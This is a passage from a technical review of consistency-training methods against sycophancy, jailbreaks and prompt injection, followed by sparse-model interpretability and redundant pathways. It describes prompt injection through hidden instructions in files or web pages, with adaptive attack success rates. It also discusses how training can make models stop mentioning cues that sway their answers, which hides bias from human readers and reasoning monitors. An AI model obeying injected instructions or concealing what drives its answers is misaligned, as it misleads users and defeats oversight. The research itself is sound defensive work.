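The comparison on gpt-oss-20b is also uneven. The listed settings imply that BCT made about 110 updates to this model, while OPCT made about 16 at a tenth of the learning rate. Since both methods stopped every adaptive attack, a much shorter BCT run might have protected the model with less damage. Qwen3-8B received about 150 OPCT updates and lost far more ability than gpt-oss-20b did. The strength of training may explain as much of the difference in lost ability as the choice of method.

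The sycophancy runs are better evidence for OPCT. Both methods made one pass through the data, and OPCT made more updates than fixed-response training. Even so, gpt-oss-20b lost 15 to 35 points on the three tests after training on fixed responses, but stayed within about 7 points of its original scores after OPCT. On the other two models, OPCT did at least as well as fixed-response training, apart from differences within the margin of error.

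Han and colleagues point out that their three tests don't cover coding, reasoning over long documents or the quality of conversation. They also didn't compare OPCT with preference training or with other kinds of reinforcement learning.

### Other uses of the same objective

Nobody seems to have repeated these experiments exactly, but other groups have used nearly the same objective on different problems. *SecOPD* (Peng, Lian and colleagues, 2026) applies it to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page, file or email that an AI agent reads. The student answers with the hidden instructions in its input, and a frozen copy scores that answer with the instructions removed from the input.

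They compared several defences on Qwen3.6-27B, training a new attacker against each and counting an attack as successful if any of ten attempts worked. The attacker succeeded on 97.9% of examples against the undefended model. Meta-SecAlign, an earlier defence that trains on fixed pairs of good and bad responses, lowered the success rate only to 94.0%. Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it to 61.2%, and the new method to 9.0%. General performance stayed within a few points of the undefended model's.

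The reinforcement learning run also used fresh responses, so fresh samples alone can't explain the gap between 61.2% and 9.0%. Peng and colleagues attribute the improvement to grading each token. A model may answer the user's question and then obey the hidden instruction in the same reply. Token-level grades can reward the first part and penalise the second, which a single grade for the whole reply can't do. On a test where the agent has to use tools, however, the new method was barely better than Meta-SecAlign, with an attack success rate of 4.7% compared with 5.5%.

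As a safeguard that OPCT lacks, Akhondzadeh and colleagues also have the student answer ordinary harmless prompts and penalise it if its answers drift from those of the frozen copy. They report little loss of multiple-choice accuracy and better recovery after a compliant opening, but some over-refusal remains. *Erase the Injected Region* (2026) extends the approach to instructions hidden in images and other media.

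Returning to recorded responses might also work if they contain more information. *RAISED* (2026) stores the frozen model's probabilities for several likely next tokens, instead of only the token it chose, and trains the student to match these probabilities with and without injected instructions. This would avoid the problem in the "First" and "The" example, although training would still cover only the recorded responses.

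### Matching only the outcome

BCT and OPCT both train the whole response. In *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, Imran and colleagues wanted to control only the behaviour that matters and leave the rest of the response free. Their method, RMCT, samples many responses to the cued and clean prompts and measures how often a chosen outcome appears in each set. It then uses reinforcement learning to move the cued rate towards the clean rate.

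Let T be 1 if a response picks the suggested option and 0 if it does not. With p for the rate on the cued prompt and p_ref for the rate on the clean one, each response to the cued prompt earns

r = −(p − p_ref)(T − p)

Suppose the model picks the suggested option in 60% of its responses to the cued prompt and 20% of its responses to the clean one. A response that picks it gets a reward of −(0.4)(0.4) = −0.16, and one that doesn't gets −(0.4)(−0.6) = +0.24, so training makes the suggested option less likely. If the cued rate falls to 20%, matching the clean rate, every reward is zero. If it falls further, to 10%, the signs reverse and picking the suggested option gets a positive reward. The method is thus meant to remove the cue's influence without teaching the model to avoid whatever the user suggests.

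The formula comes from minimising half the squared gap, ½(p − p_ref)². With p_ref held fixed, the gradient is (p − p_ref)∇p, and a standard result in reinforcement learning gives

∇p = E[ (T − p) ∇log p_θ(y | x) ]

Rewarding each response by r therefore moves the weights in the direction that shrinks the gap. Estimating p from a limited number of samples introduces a small error, which Imran and colleagues keep low by sampling 128 responses per prompt.

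RMCT also doesn't need a clean prompt, because a researcher could set p_ref to the average rate across several wordings. This would suit the reworded questions that BCT and ACT handle poorly. Imran and colleagues describe this option but did not test it.

They trained Llama 3.1 8B and gpt-oss-20b on fairly easy questions. The training cue was an argument for a wrong answer that the user claimed to have read somewhere. They then tested both models with this cue and five others on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions.

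BCT reduced the effect of the training cue more than RMCT did. On the five held-out cues, the methods did equally well on Llama, but only RMCT helped gpt-oss-20b overall. BCT made that model more likely to stick to a wrong answer planted earlier in the conversation, which cancelled its gains on the other cues.

Accuracy on the clean questions did not change significantly after either method. The untrained models scored only 13% and 11% on this exam, though, so a loss would be hard to detect. Imran and colleagues did not report general tests like those Han and colleagues used.

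### When the model stops mentioning the cue

The more important difference was in how often the models' responses mentioned the cue. Imran and colleagues measured this on questions where adding the cue had switched the answer to the suggested option. After BCT, both models mentioned the training cue much less often, and the held-out cues much less often on average. Control models, trained only on clean prompts, showed no such drop. RMCT caused no significant drop for any held-out cue, but it did make gpt-oss-20b mention the training cue less.

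This is because BCT trains the model on saved responses to prompts that contained no cue. Those responses never mention a cue, so training on them makes any mention of the cue less likely, whether or not the cue affects the answer. RMCT's reward depends only on the final choice, so a response can discuss the cue at length without penalty. The reward can still discourage such discussion indirectly if most responses that mention the cue also follow it.

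Losing these mentions is a drawback because people use a model's written reasoning to check its answers. A reader knows to be suspicious when a model writes that the user seems to prefer A and then picks A, but has no warning if the model picks A for the same reason and gives a tidy argument that never mentions the user. Automated monitors that scan AI agents' reasoning have the same problem. BCT may therefore leave fewer biased answers but make the remaining ones harder to catch.

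Some of the measured drop could be an artefact. Imran and colleagues sampled one response per prompt, so some answers will have switched to the suggested option by chance, and the model would be less likely to mention the cue in those. For example, if the cue causes 30 switches, 24 of which mention it, and another 10 happen by chance and don't mention it, the mention rate is 24 out of 40, or 60%. If training removes 20 of the switches caused by the cue and the model still mentions the cue in 80% of the remaining 10, the rate falls to 8 out of 20, or 40%.

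But this can't be the whole explanation. On gpt-oss-20b, mentions fell even though BCT did not significantly reduce switching on the held-out cues. On Llama, RMCT reduced switching as much as BCT did, but without the same fall in mentions.

OPCT probably discourages mentioning the cue, as BCT does, since its teacher has not seen the cue either. If the student gives the first token of a remark about the user's opinion a probability of 0.3 and the teacher gives it 0.001, the penalty for that token is ln 300, or about 5.7. Han and colleagues did not measure how often their models mention cues, but in one of their examples the OPCT-trained gpt-oss-20b still did. Asked for an "unbiased opinion" on why a wrong answer was right, it noted the request, said the answer was wrong and chose the correct one.

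Another approach is to train models to discuss such influences openly. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) gives extra information to a frozen copy of the model, keeps only the responses that clearly describe how the model used or rejected an intervention in the prompt, and fine-tunes the model on them.

### RMCT compared with the other methods

In *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) trained two small models on the same 1,213 questions with BCT, ACT, attention consistency training (AttCT) and RMCT, but not OPCT. The models answered with a single letter and no reasoning, so the study cannot show whether RMCT preserves mentions of the cue.

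The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B. Each figure is the percentage-point drop in how often a wrong suggestion changed an answer that the model got right without the suggestion.

| Method | Training cue | Five held-out cues |
|---|---|---|
| BCT | 20 | 0 |
| ACT | 32 | 10 |
| AttCT | 28 | 7 |
| RMCT | 51 | 23 |

RMCT was clearly the best method on this model. It also had the best scores on Gemma 2 2B, but partly because the trained model favoured answer D, which it gave to 54% of questions that had no cue. A model that favours D will tend to resist suggestions of A, B or C. When Gupta and colleagues adjusted for this preference, RMCT's advantage over BCT on held-out cues nearly disappeared.

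Several earlier RMCT runs on Gemma had collapsed completely into the empty solution, giving one constant answer. RMCT takes its target rate from the model in training, not from a frozen copy, so a model that always answers D has the same rates with and without the cue, and every reward is zero. Only a mild penalty for drifting from the original model discourages this. Imran and colleagues had proposed an extra reward that ties the clean rate to its starting value, but they left it out because they did not expect the target to drift in their experiments. The Gemma results suggest that other researchers should not assume the target will stay stable.

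All four methods had a drawback that the usual tests don't detect. They reduced the influence of correct suggestions about as much as that of wrong ones, which matters because users are sometimes right. This is expected, because under each method the model scores best by ignoring the cue. The same reasoning applies to OPCT.

*Treat Bias as Noise* describes a different form of reinforcement learning, in which the cue is right half the time and the model loses reward only for following it to a wrong answer. On two small Qwen3 models, this improved accuracy when the cue was wrong and preserved it when the cue was right. Unlike RMCT, the method requires training data with known correct answers.

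Gupta and colleagues also checked whether training had removed the pathway that carries the cue. Earlier work had identified a few attention heads that read the cue and pass its effect to the answer. On questions where the cue still caused an error after training, they reset these heads to their values on the clean prompt. This corrected 60% to 91% of the errors, depending on the model and method, while resetting random heads in the same layers corrected at most 12%. The pathway therefore still worked after all four kinds of training, at least on the questions where training had failed. For ACT and AttCT, most of the improvement came from changes in earlier layers, which may reduce how much of the cue reaches these heads.

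### The cost in computation

BCT can generate its responses once and reuse them, while OPCT must generate new ones throughout training and have the frozen copy score each one. In Han and colleagues' experiments, training three models against sycophancy with OPCT took about 48 hours and cost about $50 on a rented service. Six runs of fixed-response training took about 2.5 hours, including the time to generate the data, and cost about $9. The jailbreak runs took 16 hours with OPCT and about 20 minutes with BCT. These sums are small, but the ratios would matter for a much larger model.

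RMCT needs many samples because it has to estimate a rate for every prompt. Imran and colleagues used 64 questions, with 128 responses to each of two prompts, or 16,384 responses in total. Their BCT runs used 4,096 examples, half of them ordinary instruction-following data, so RMCT needed about four times as many responses. But RMCT worked with only 64 questions, while BCT had no significant effect in their trials with fewer than about 2,000.

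## Can a model be retrained or distilled into a sparser one without losing performance?

Gupta and colleagues found that consistency training can make a model's behaviour less variable while the attention heads that carry a cue keep working. Other researchers reduce the number of internal connections directly. They either remove most of the connections from a dense model, in which nearly every weight and attention connection is in use, or train a new model with most of its weights at zero.

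A model can keep almost all of its performance if only its attention is made sparse. A 7-billion-parameter model kept 0.44% of its attention connections and predicted text about 4% less well. By contrast, a model with few nonzero weights needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to match a dense one. None of these studies measured whether the sparser model gave more consistent answers to equivalent prompts.

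### Closing attention connections in a finished model

An ordinary attention head never gives the current token or any earlier one a weight of exactly zero, so a little information flows along every connection, or edge. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, added a gate to each edge that can close it completely. The gate between token i and an earlier token j is

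Aᵢⱼ = 1 with probability σ(qᵢ · kⱼ), and 0 otherwise

Here qᵢ and kⱼ are vectors that the head already computes to set its attention weights, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The gates therefore need no new parameters, so training could start from an existing model's weights. If a head gives three tokens weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and only the first gate is open, it passes on 0.7 times the first token's information and nothing from the other two.

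Training reduces the expected number of open gates, which is the sum of their probabilities. A gate with q · k = 2 adds 0.88 to this sum, and one with q · k = −6 adds only 0.002. With A_l for the gates in layer l, the full problem is

minimise Σ_l E|A_l| subject to CE ≤ τ

CE is the cross-entropy loss, the average of −log p for the token that actually comes next, and τ is the highest loss the researchers will accept. To enforce the limit, training minimises

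Σ_l E|A_l| + λ(CE − τ)

and keeps adjusting λ. When the loss is above τ, λ grows and the model concentrates on prediction. When the loss is below τ, λ shrinks and more gates close. The researchers thus choose the price in advance, and training finds how sparse the model can become at that price.

They also added a KL divergence term that keeps the sparse model's predictions close to the dense model's, so the method is partly distillation. In their experience, this made training more stable.

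### What sparse attention costs

| Model | Edges still active | Loss of dense model | Loss target for sparse model | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | 0.22% | 3.48 | 3.50 | 2% |
| OLMo-7B | 0.44% | 2.25 | 2.29 | 4% |

Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, and is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model chooses between. For OLMo it rose from about 9.5 to 9.9. Both models finished within 0.01 of their loss targets, so OLMo's actual increase was between 3% and 5%. The abstract's phrase "without sacrificing performance" slightly overstates the result, but the drop in performance was small. The sparse OLMo also scored close to the original on a set of standard benchmarks.

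For GPT-2, the comparison probably understates the cost. The sparse model had a week of extra training on 64-token passages, while the dense model had none. A dense GPT-2 with the same extra training might well have ended below 3.48. This matters less for OLMo, which the researchers trained on the same dataset its original developers used.

Another limitation is that sparse OLMo was trained on passages of 512 tokens, although OLMo can read 2,048. To check longer texts, the researchers trained a dense and a sparse version of Llama 3.2 1B on the same 5 billion tokens, with a context length of 8,192 tokens. On two tests of finding a planted item in a long text, the sparse model scored 91.9% and 92.2%, and the dense model 91.8% and 92.5%. These results are encouraging, but finding one item may need only a few edges, and combining facts from many places would be a harder test.

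Training took 7 days for GPT-2 and 14 for OLMo, each on a single H100 graphics processor. The resulting models don't take less compute to run, because the software still has to compute every gate.

Draye and colleagues suggest that much of a transformer's attention computation is redundant, though the percentages make the reduction sound more dramatic than it is. In a 64-token passage, a head has 2,080 possible edges, and keeping 0.22% of them leaves about five. Across GPT-2's 144 heads, that is about ten edges per token. Many of the closed edges probably carried very little information. For instance, later layers of the dense GPT-2 direct much of their attention to the first token whatever the text is about, and this pattern almost disappeared in the sparse version.

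### Smaller circuits, but not the old ones

The researchers then used activation patching to find the smallest set of heads that preserved 90% of a model's preference for the right answer. To continue a repeated string of letters, the dense GPT-2 needed 61 heads and the sparse one 9. On other tasks, such as working out who received a ball or naming a year later than one already mentioned, the sparse models needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads. The number of edges fell further, by a factor of 5.4 to 97.

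Sparse training moved much of the work to different heads. On two tasks, only 40–50% of GPT-2's most important heads were the same before and after training. Individual edges overlapped by 5–10%, compared with 2–5% for heads paired at random. If training had only deleted spare routes, nearly all the heads that were important afterwards should have been important before. Draye and colleagues expected the circuits to change and don't regard it as a fault, but anyone who has studied a dense model's circuits would have to study them again after sparse training.

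The researchers mostly looked for a separate circuit for each prompt. When they ranked the heads once for a whole task, the sparse circuits were still smaller, so some of the same heads must serve many prompts. However, the prompts within a task are not equivalent inputs, because they differ in their names or years and often have different right answers. The researchers did not test whether a reworded prompt got the same answer more often.

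### Training with sparse weights from the start

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI made the weights themselves sparse in small transformers trained on Python code. After every training update, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. They gradually reduced the share of weights they kept over the first half of training, to about one in a thousand in the sparsest models.

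To compare circuits, they wrote 20 simple tasks that each involve choosing between two possible next tokens, such as closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of neurons and other units that could still do the task with every other unit frozen at its average value. They measured circuit size in edges, the nonzero weights between the remaining units. The sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of a dense model with the same loss on ordinary code.

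The circuit for quotation marks has only 12 units and 9 edges. An early layer detects the opening quotation mark and whether it is single or double. A later attention head finds that token and copies its type to the end of the string. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that researchers can interpret many weights individually, far more than in dense models.

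Strong pressure towards sparsity evidently doesn't collapse every redundant pathway. In a circuit that counts brackets, two successive attention layers wrote nearly the same signal to the same place. When Gao and colleagues replaced the second signal with a rescaled copy of the first, the loss on ordinary code rose by 0.0007, compared with 0.004 when they deleted the second signal. They concluded that the second layer was redundant there and left it out of their description of the circuit.

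### The price of sparse weights

For a model of a given total size, setting more weights to zero makes its circuits smaller but its predictions worse. Widening the model while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improved its predictions and also made its circuits smaller. The wider model has more places to put those weights, so each neuron needs fewer connections.

Gao and colleagues could keep the circuits in their sparse models simple only up to tens of millions of nonzero weights, far fewer than current language models have. The sparse models also needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computation, in training and in use, as dense models of similar ability.

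Much of that inefficiency comes from hardware. Graphics processors are fastest when they multiply solid blocks of numbers, and scattered nonzero weights don't form such blocks. An H100 can do about 989 trillion operations a second on dense blocks and about 60 trillion otherwise. Better software would narrow the gap, but Gao and colleagues do not expect sparse models ever to catch up. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that both limits still held in November 2026.

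A milder form of sparsity may reduce capability less. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes a language model that uses only the most active neurons in each MLP layer. The model's loss follows a power law in width and sparsity, so making the model moderately wider can make up for extreme sparsity.

### Does a small circuit mean fewer routes?

A small circuit is weaker evidence of fewer routes than it seems, because a search for the smallest sufficient circuit is designed to leave out redundant pathways. If a model has five interchangeable copies of a pathway, each able to do the task alone, the smallest sufficient circuit contains one copy, as it would in a model that had only one.

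Deleting the circuit from the full model is a better test, because the model could still do the task if it had spare copies of the circuit. Gao and colleagues did this, and performance on their tasks collapsed. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) later reported a less clear result for a sparse model with GPT-2's dimensions, where deleting the circuits did little or no harm on two of four tasks. The model may have had backups, or the search may have picked the wrong units, since it considered only units in the MLP layers and the attention layers may have done most of the computation for those tasks.

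The search can also find circuits that the model doesn't use. *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) repeated the OpenAI experiments on simple stories and again found smaller circuits in sparse models on two of three tasks, with mixed results on the third. But Drori then searched for a circuit that completed sentences with "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's, where the sensible answers were "he" and "she". A circuit of about 30 units did this nonsense task with over 95% accuracy, while the real task took about 10 units.

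In another test, the model had to choose "him" or "her" to match the first of two names. Drori searched for circuits using only sentences with one man and one woman, so a circuit could succeed by choosing the pronoun that didn't match the second name. When both names had the same gender, the full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81%, but many of the circuits gave it almost none.

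Drori blames the search procedure rather than sparse training. Still, circuit size is the main evidence that sparse models compute more simply, so how much they improve is uncertain until someone repeats the comparison with a better search.

### Why pruning did not simplify a vision model

Pruning, which deletes the least important weights from a finished model, would take much less compute. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (Zhang, 2026) tested whether pruning also simplifies the computation in DeiT-III, a transformer that classifies photographs. Zhang removed 70% or 90% of the model's weights, then trained the pruned models further to recover accuracy.

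At 70% sparsity, accuracy stayed within a few points of the original 83.7%. At 90%, it fell to about 62%. For each of 100 kinds of object, Zhang then looked for the smallest set of units that could reproduce the model's decisions. Pruning made these circuits slightly larger, from 15.0% of the units in the dense model to between 15.6% and 15.9% in the main pruned models.

Counting weights would have suggested the opposite, since the pruned circuits contained about 3 times fewer weights at 70% sparsity and 9 times fewer at 90%, but only because pruning had removed weights throughout the model. The 16-fold figure from Gao and colleagues has the same problem, because they counted edges, and a sparse model has fewer edges between any given set of units. Edge counting can't explain their whole result, though, because Drori counted units and still found smaller circuits on two tasks.

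Zhang also had to correct for layer normalisation, a step that rescales activations to a standard size. After a search deletes most units, this step amplifies the few that remain, so they can compensate for the deleted ones. Without a limit on this effect, the pruned models' circuits could look smaller than the dense model's. Drori saw the same effect in language models, where holding the rescaling fixed made the circuits much larger.

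Zhang hypothesises that pruning gave different results from sparse training because a model trained under a sparsity constraint can organise its computation around it, while pruning removes weights from a computation that developed without one. The pruned models were trained further, but that training did not reward simpler circuits. The results from Draye and colleagues fit the hypothesis, because their models started dense but trained for a long time under a penalty on edges, and much of the computation moved to other heads. Testing Zhang's hypothesis would require training the same vision model with sparse weights from scratch.

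The study compares accuracy and circuits, and did not check whether harmless changes to a photograph altered the model's answer less often after pruning.

### Distilling a dense model into sparser parts

Yan and colleagues kept the pretrained model but rewrote its weight matrices. They replaced each matrix W with a product of two sparse matrices, A and B, chosen to minimise

E[ ‖ hW − hAB ‖² ]

where h is an input that the matrix receives on real text. Each column of A reads from a few of the input's numbers, and the matching row of B writes to a few of the output's. The result is a set of narrow channels that researchers can switch off one at a time.

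They did this to all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 at once, leaving about 32% as many nonzero weights. The small errors added up, and the loss was 3.90. Fine-tuning the remaining weights lowered it to 3.44. A model trained from the start with the same number of nonzero weights reached 3.45.

The rewritten model needed 20.6 million tokens of training text, less than 1% of the 2.9 billion used for the sparse one. This comparison favours the rewritten model because it excludes the text used to train GPT-2, and because the sparse model had completed only 58% of its planned training. Matching another sparse model also doesn't show how much worse the rewritten model is than the original GPT-2. In larger models, the researchers replaced only one matrix at a time, which left the loss almost unchanged in the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5.

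The rewritten matrices gave smaller circuits than other ways of dividing up the same model. But each pair of matrices approximates the one it replaced, so the model probably keeps most of its original heads and routes, including any redundant ones. Yan and colleagues measured loss and circuit size but did not compare answers to equivalent prompts.

Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model to study an existing dense one, not to replace it. They connected the two at every layer with "bridges" that translate each model's activations into the other's. They trained the sparse model and bridges to reproduce the dense model's predictions when the computation began in one model and finished in the other. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change back, the dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote.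 A second test, on punctuation at the end of a line, had a weaker effect. These are early results on a four-layer model.

Some layers may already be sparse in practice. *Secret mixtures of experts inside your LLM* (2025) reports distilling single MLP layers from two small language models into sparse students, which use only some of their parameters for each input. The sparse students imitated the layers much better than dense students with the same number of active parameters, but had almost no advantage on random inputs with the same mean and covariance as the real ones. The sparse structure seems to depend on the kind of text the model normally processes, so a student that is accurate on ordinary text may be less accurate on unusual inputs.

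Ordinary distillation into a smaller dense model has a sparsifying effect of another kind. Wang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Knowledge Distillation for Large Language Models*, studied interactions between words in the prompt. In the phrase "a green hand", for example, "green" and "hand" together suggest a beginner, though neither does alone. To measure such an effect, they hide words and record how the score of the right answer changes. For two words the interaction is

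I = v(both) − v(first only) − v(second only) + v(neither)

With invented scores of 2.0, 0.2, 0.3 and 0, the interaction is 1.5.

Across six distillation methods, student models came to rely on fewer strong interactions between words, while ordinary fine-tuning did not have a similar effect. The students also shared more of these interactions with their teachers after distillation. For LLaMA-7B, the share of the strongest interactions that matched the teacher's rose from 21% to between 22% and 32%. Interactions among many words weakened the most. Adding a penalty on these many-word interactions improved the students' scores, including on tasks unlike the training data.

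This distillation result is the most relevant to rewording, because a model that depends on fewer combinations of words might change its response less when one word changes. But Wang and colleagues scored answers by their overlap with reference answers, so their scores don't show whether the model responds the same way to rewordings of a prompt. Their interactions also describe only how the output depends on the input, and a model could produce the same interactions through many internal pathways or few.

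### Would a sparser model answer more consistently?

The training objectives give little reason to expect a sparser model to have lower behavioural variance. Draye and colleagues train the sparse model to predict text as well as the dense one and to make the same predictions. If it matched the dense model perfectly, it would answer each wording of a question correctly just as often, so it would have the same behavioural variance even with fewer routes. In practice the match is imperfect, so the variance could rise or fall with little change in the average loss.

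The bracket-counting circuit from Gao and colleagues comes closest to a direct test. The circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two by averaging a signal from the opening brackets in the text so far. The researchers placed a comment containing unmatched brackets before a simple list. Python ignores comments, so the right answer was still one bracket, but the model wrote two. The irrelevant comment changed the sparse model's answer through the same simple circuit that normally produces it.

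The averaging also made the model fail on long nested lists, where each bracket changes the average less. The researchers worked out from the circuit which inputs would cause this failure. Dense models of similar ability failed in the same way, so sparse training made the weakness easier to find but did not make the model more reliable on these lists.

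## Do redundant pathways make a model less steady or more robust?

Making a model sparser would reduce behavioural variance only if redundant pathways cause some of that variance. They might, because each extra pathway is another way for an irrelevant remark in the prompt to affect the answer. But if the pathways make different errors, those errors can average out, and removing pathways would then make the model less steady. Experiments show clearly that redundancy protects a model when researchers damage its internal parts, but not whether it helps or hurts when someone rewords a prompt.

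### Why extra routes might cause variance

A cue that reaches the answer by several routes is hard to block. Irpan and colleagues found that overwriting a model's activations at one layer removed less than half as much of the cue's effect as overwriting them at every layer. Training that closes only one route would have the same problem. If the cue had five equal routes, for example, 80% of its effect would remain.

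Different wordings of a question may also activate different pathways. Suppose a model has learned one dose for a drug under its brand name and a different dose under its generic name. Its answer then depends on which name the user types. A model that linked both names to the same drug before looking up the dose would give the same answer either way, though not necessarily the correct one.

These arguments show how redundancy could cause variance, but not how often it does. Models can become steadier without losing pathways. Gupta, Zhang and Jin found that the heads carrying a cue still worked after consistency training had reduced the cue's influence. A model with few pathways can still be unsteady. For example, a sparse model from Gao and colleagues miscounted brackets because of an irrelevant comment.

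### Why extra routes might reduce it

Suppose n routes each estimate the score of the right answer, and the model averages their estimates. Each estimate has an error that changes with the wording of the prompt. The errors have variance s², and any two of them have correlation r, which is 1 if they always rise and fall together and 0 if they are unrelated. The variance of the average is

(1/n²) × [ n s² + n(n − 1) r s² ] = s² ( r + (1 − r)/n )

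If a model averages the outputs of n routes, each with variance s² and with correlation r between any two, the variance of the average is (1/n²)[ns² + n(n − 1)rs²]. The first term in the square brackets is the sum of the routes' own variances, and the second is the sum of the covariances between them. The expression simplifies to s²(r + (1 − r)/n), which is 0.4s² when r = 0.2 and n = 4. A single route has variance s², so collapsing the four routes into one would make the variance 2.5 times as large.

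| Number of routes | r = 0 | r = 0.2 | r = 0.8 | r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | s² | s² | s² | s² |
| 2 | 0.5s² | 0.6s² | 0.9s² | s² |
| 4 | 0.25s² | 0.4s² | 0.85s² | s² |
| Very many | 0 | 0.2s² | 0.8s² | s² |

A transformer adds contributions instead of averaging them, but this makes little difference. The sum of four routes is four times their average, so the signal and the error are both four times as large and the ratio between them is the same.

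The correlation between the routes' errors, r, matters more than the number of routes. If a user's remark pushes every route towards the same wrong answer, r is close to 1, and the number of routes hardly affects the variance. If two routes have exactly opposite errors, r is −1 and the errors cancel.

The formula also assumes that all routes are equally noisy. If two routes have unrelated errors with variances of 1 and 9, their plain average has a variance of (1 + 9)/4 = 2.5. Deleting the noisy route reduces the variance to 1, which makes the model steadier. Keeping both routes but giving the noisy one only a tenth of the weight would reduce it further, to 0.81 × 1 + 0.01 × 9 = 0.9. Removing routes can therefore make a model more or less steady, depending on which routes a method removes and how the model weighs the rest.

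### Early studies of self-repair

Researchers first noticed how much redundancy language models have when they removed components and found that later ones made up for the loss, an effect called self-repair. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied one form of it by giving a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model 1,209 factual prompts and replacing the output of one attention layer at a time with that layer's output on other prompts.

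The researchers measured the effect on the logit of the model's preferred answer, the score that the model converts into a probability. When they removed a layer that had raised this score, a later attention layer often raised it more than before, and some late MLP layers that had been lowering it now lowered it less. For layers in the middle of the network, these changes together restored about 70% of the lost score. For layer 23 of 32, the size of the removed contribution accounted for 92% of the variance in how much later layers compensated.

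This model showed the effect even though it was trained without dropout, which had been an earlier explanation. Dropout randomly switches off parts of a network during training, so it might teach the network to cope with missing parts. McGrath and colleagues found the effect puzzling because a model in normal use never loses a layer. They guessed that training might occasionally break components, which would favour networks with backups.

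Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single attention heads from several model families while the models processed ordinary text. Later components often compensated for the missing head, an effect called self-repair, but the compensation was incomplete and very uneven. For the same head, they could restore almost nothing on one token and more than was lost on another. The neurons responsible also varied, and in one small model no neuron ranked among the top ten compensating neurons on more than 16% of the tokens examined.

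This unevenness offers some support for the idea that different inputs use different routes, but Rushing and Nanda compared unrelated texts, not rewordings of the same request.

They also found that some self-repair involves no second route. Removing a head usually shrinks the model's final vector, and layer normalisation then amplifies what remains. They roughly estimated that this amplification made up for about 30% of a head's direct contribution on average.

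Self-repair can also occur when a later component normally opposes the removed one. Suppose component P adds x to the score of the right answer, and a later component N responds by subtracting 0.7x, leaving a net gain of 0.3x. Removing P also stops N's subtraction, so the score falls by only 0.3x, even though P had been contributing x. P therefore looks nearly redundant in this test, although no other component has replaced its contribution.

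### Backups or counterweights?

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives causal evidence that the compensating components matter. On sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", GPT-2 favours the correct name ("Mary") over the other ("John") by an average of 2.57 logits. Three heads do much of the copying of the correct name, but removing all three reduced the margin by only 0.28, or 11%, because eight other heads compensated. Removing the three main heads and the eight backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the separate removals.

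The researchers identified backups as heads whose removal mattered more once the main heads were gone. When they removed the main heads and froze the backups at their normal outputs to keep them from responding, the margin fell sharply. Removing other sets of three heads that did similar damage did not reveal the same backups, so the response depends on which heads are missing, not just on the amount of damage.

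Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair consists of releasing opposition that was already there. They asked four models whether factual statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried just over half of the verdict. Instead of deleting these neurons, the researchers moved their signal in steps from its normal value (λ = 1) through a neutral midpoint (λ = 0) to its value for the opposite verdict (λ = −1). They then measured how much each later component contributed to the right verdict:

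E(λ) = own + γλ

Here "own" is what the component contributes at the neutral midpoint, and γ is how strongly it responds to the signal. If own is 1 and γ is −3, the component contributes −2 normally and +1 at the midpoint. Its contribution changes linearly with the signal, even though it appears to switch from harming the answer to helping it. Ahmad and colleagues call a component with a negative γ a counterweight.

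Of 81 later components, 68 responded reliably to the signal, and 52 of those were counterweights. The lines also predicted the response at intermediate steps fairly well. On GPT-2's name task, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed the same rule, and all seven were counterweights. The researchers chose the 81 components because they promote or suppress words related to truth and falsity, so counterweights may be less common elsewhere.

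This does not contradict the freezing experiment, since a counterweight's response can matter as much as a backup's. But the difference matters when collapsing redundant pathways, because removing a true spare copy leaves the normal answer unchanged, while removing a counterweight makes the model react more strongly to the signal it opposed. In the example of P and N, deleting N raises the combined contribution from 0.3x to x. If part of x comes from an irrelevant remark, the effect of that part more than triples.

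Opposition of this kind is also common in undamaged models. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that layers partly cancel the output of the layer just before them in five of seven model families. When the researchers doubled one layer's output, the next layer opposed it more strongly, so the cancellation depends on that output. They suggest that one layer adds several possible readings of a word and the next removes those that don't fit the context. If so, cancellation that looks wasteful could be filtering out misreadings, but they did not test this idea or compare results across reworded prompts. GPT-2 has backup heads but lacks this pattern, so the cancellation doesn't explain all self-repair.

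### Larger models may compensate less

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) suggest in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* that the protection may weaken as models get larger. They used the same kind of name task on six Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, and removed enough heads to take away 0.5 logits of direct support for the right name. The smallest model finished 0.05 logits above its original margin, while the largest finished 0.38 logits below its own.

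The smallest model has heads that lower the score of the name it is about to predict. Removing the copying heads weakened this effect, which accounted for much of the model's self-repair. The opposing heads normally reduce the margin by an amount equal to about a quarter of the margin itself. In the largest model the equivalent figure was only about 5%, so weakening the effect could restore less of the margin.

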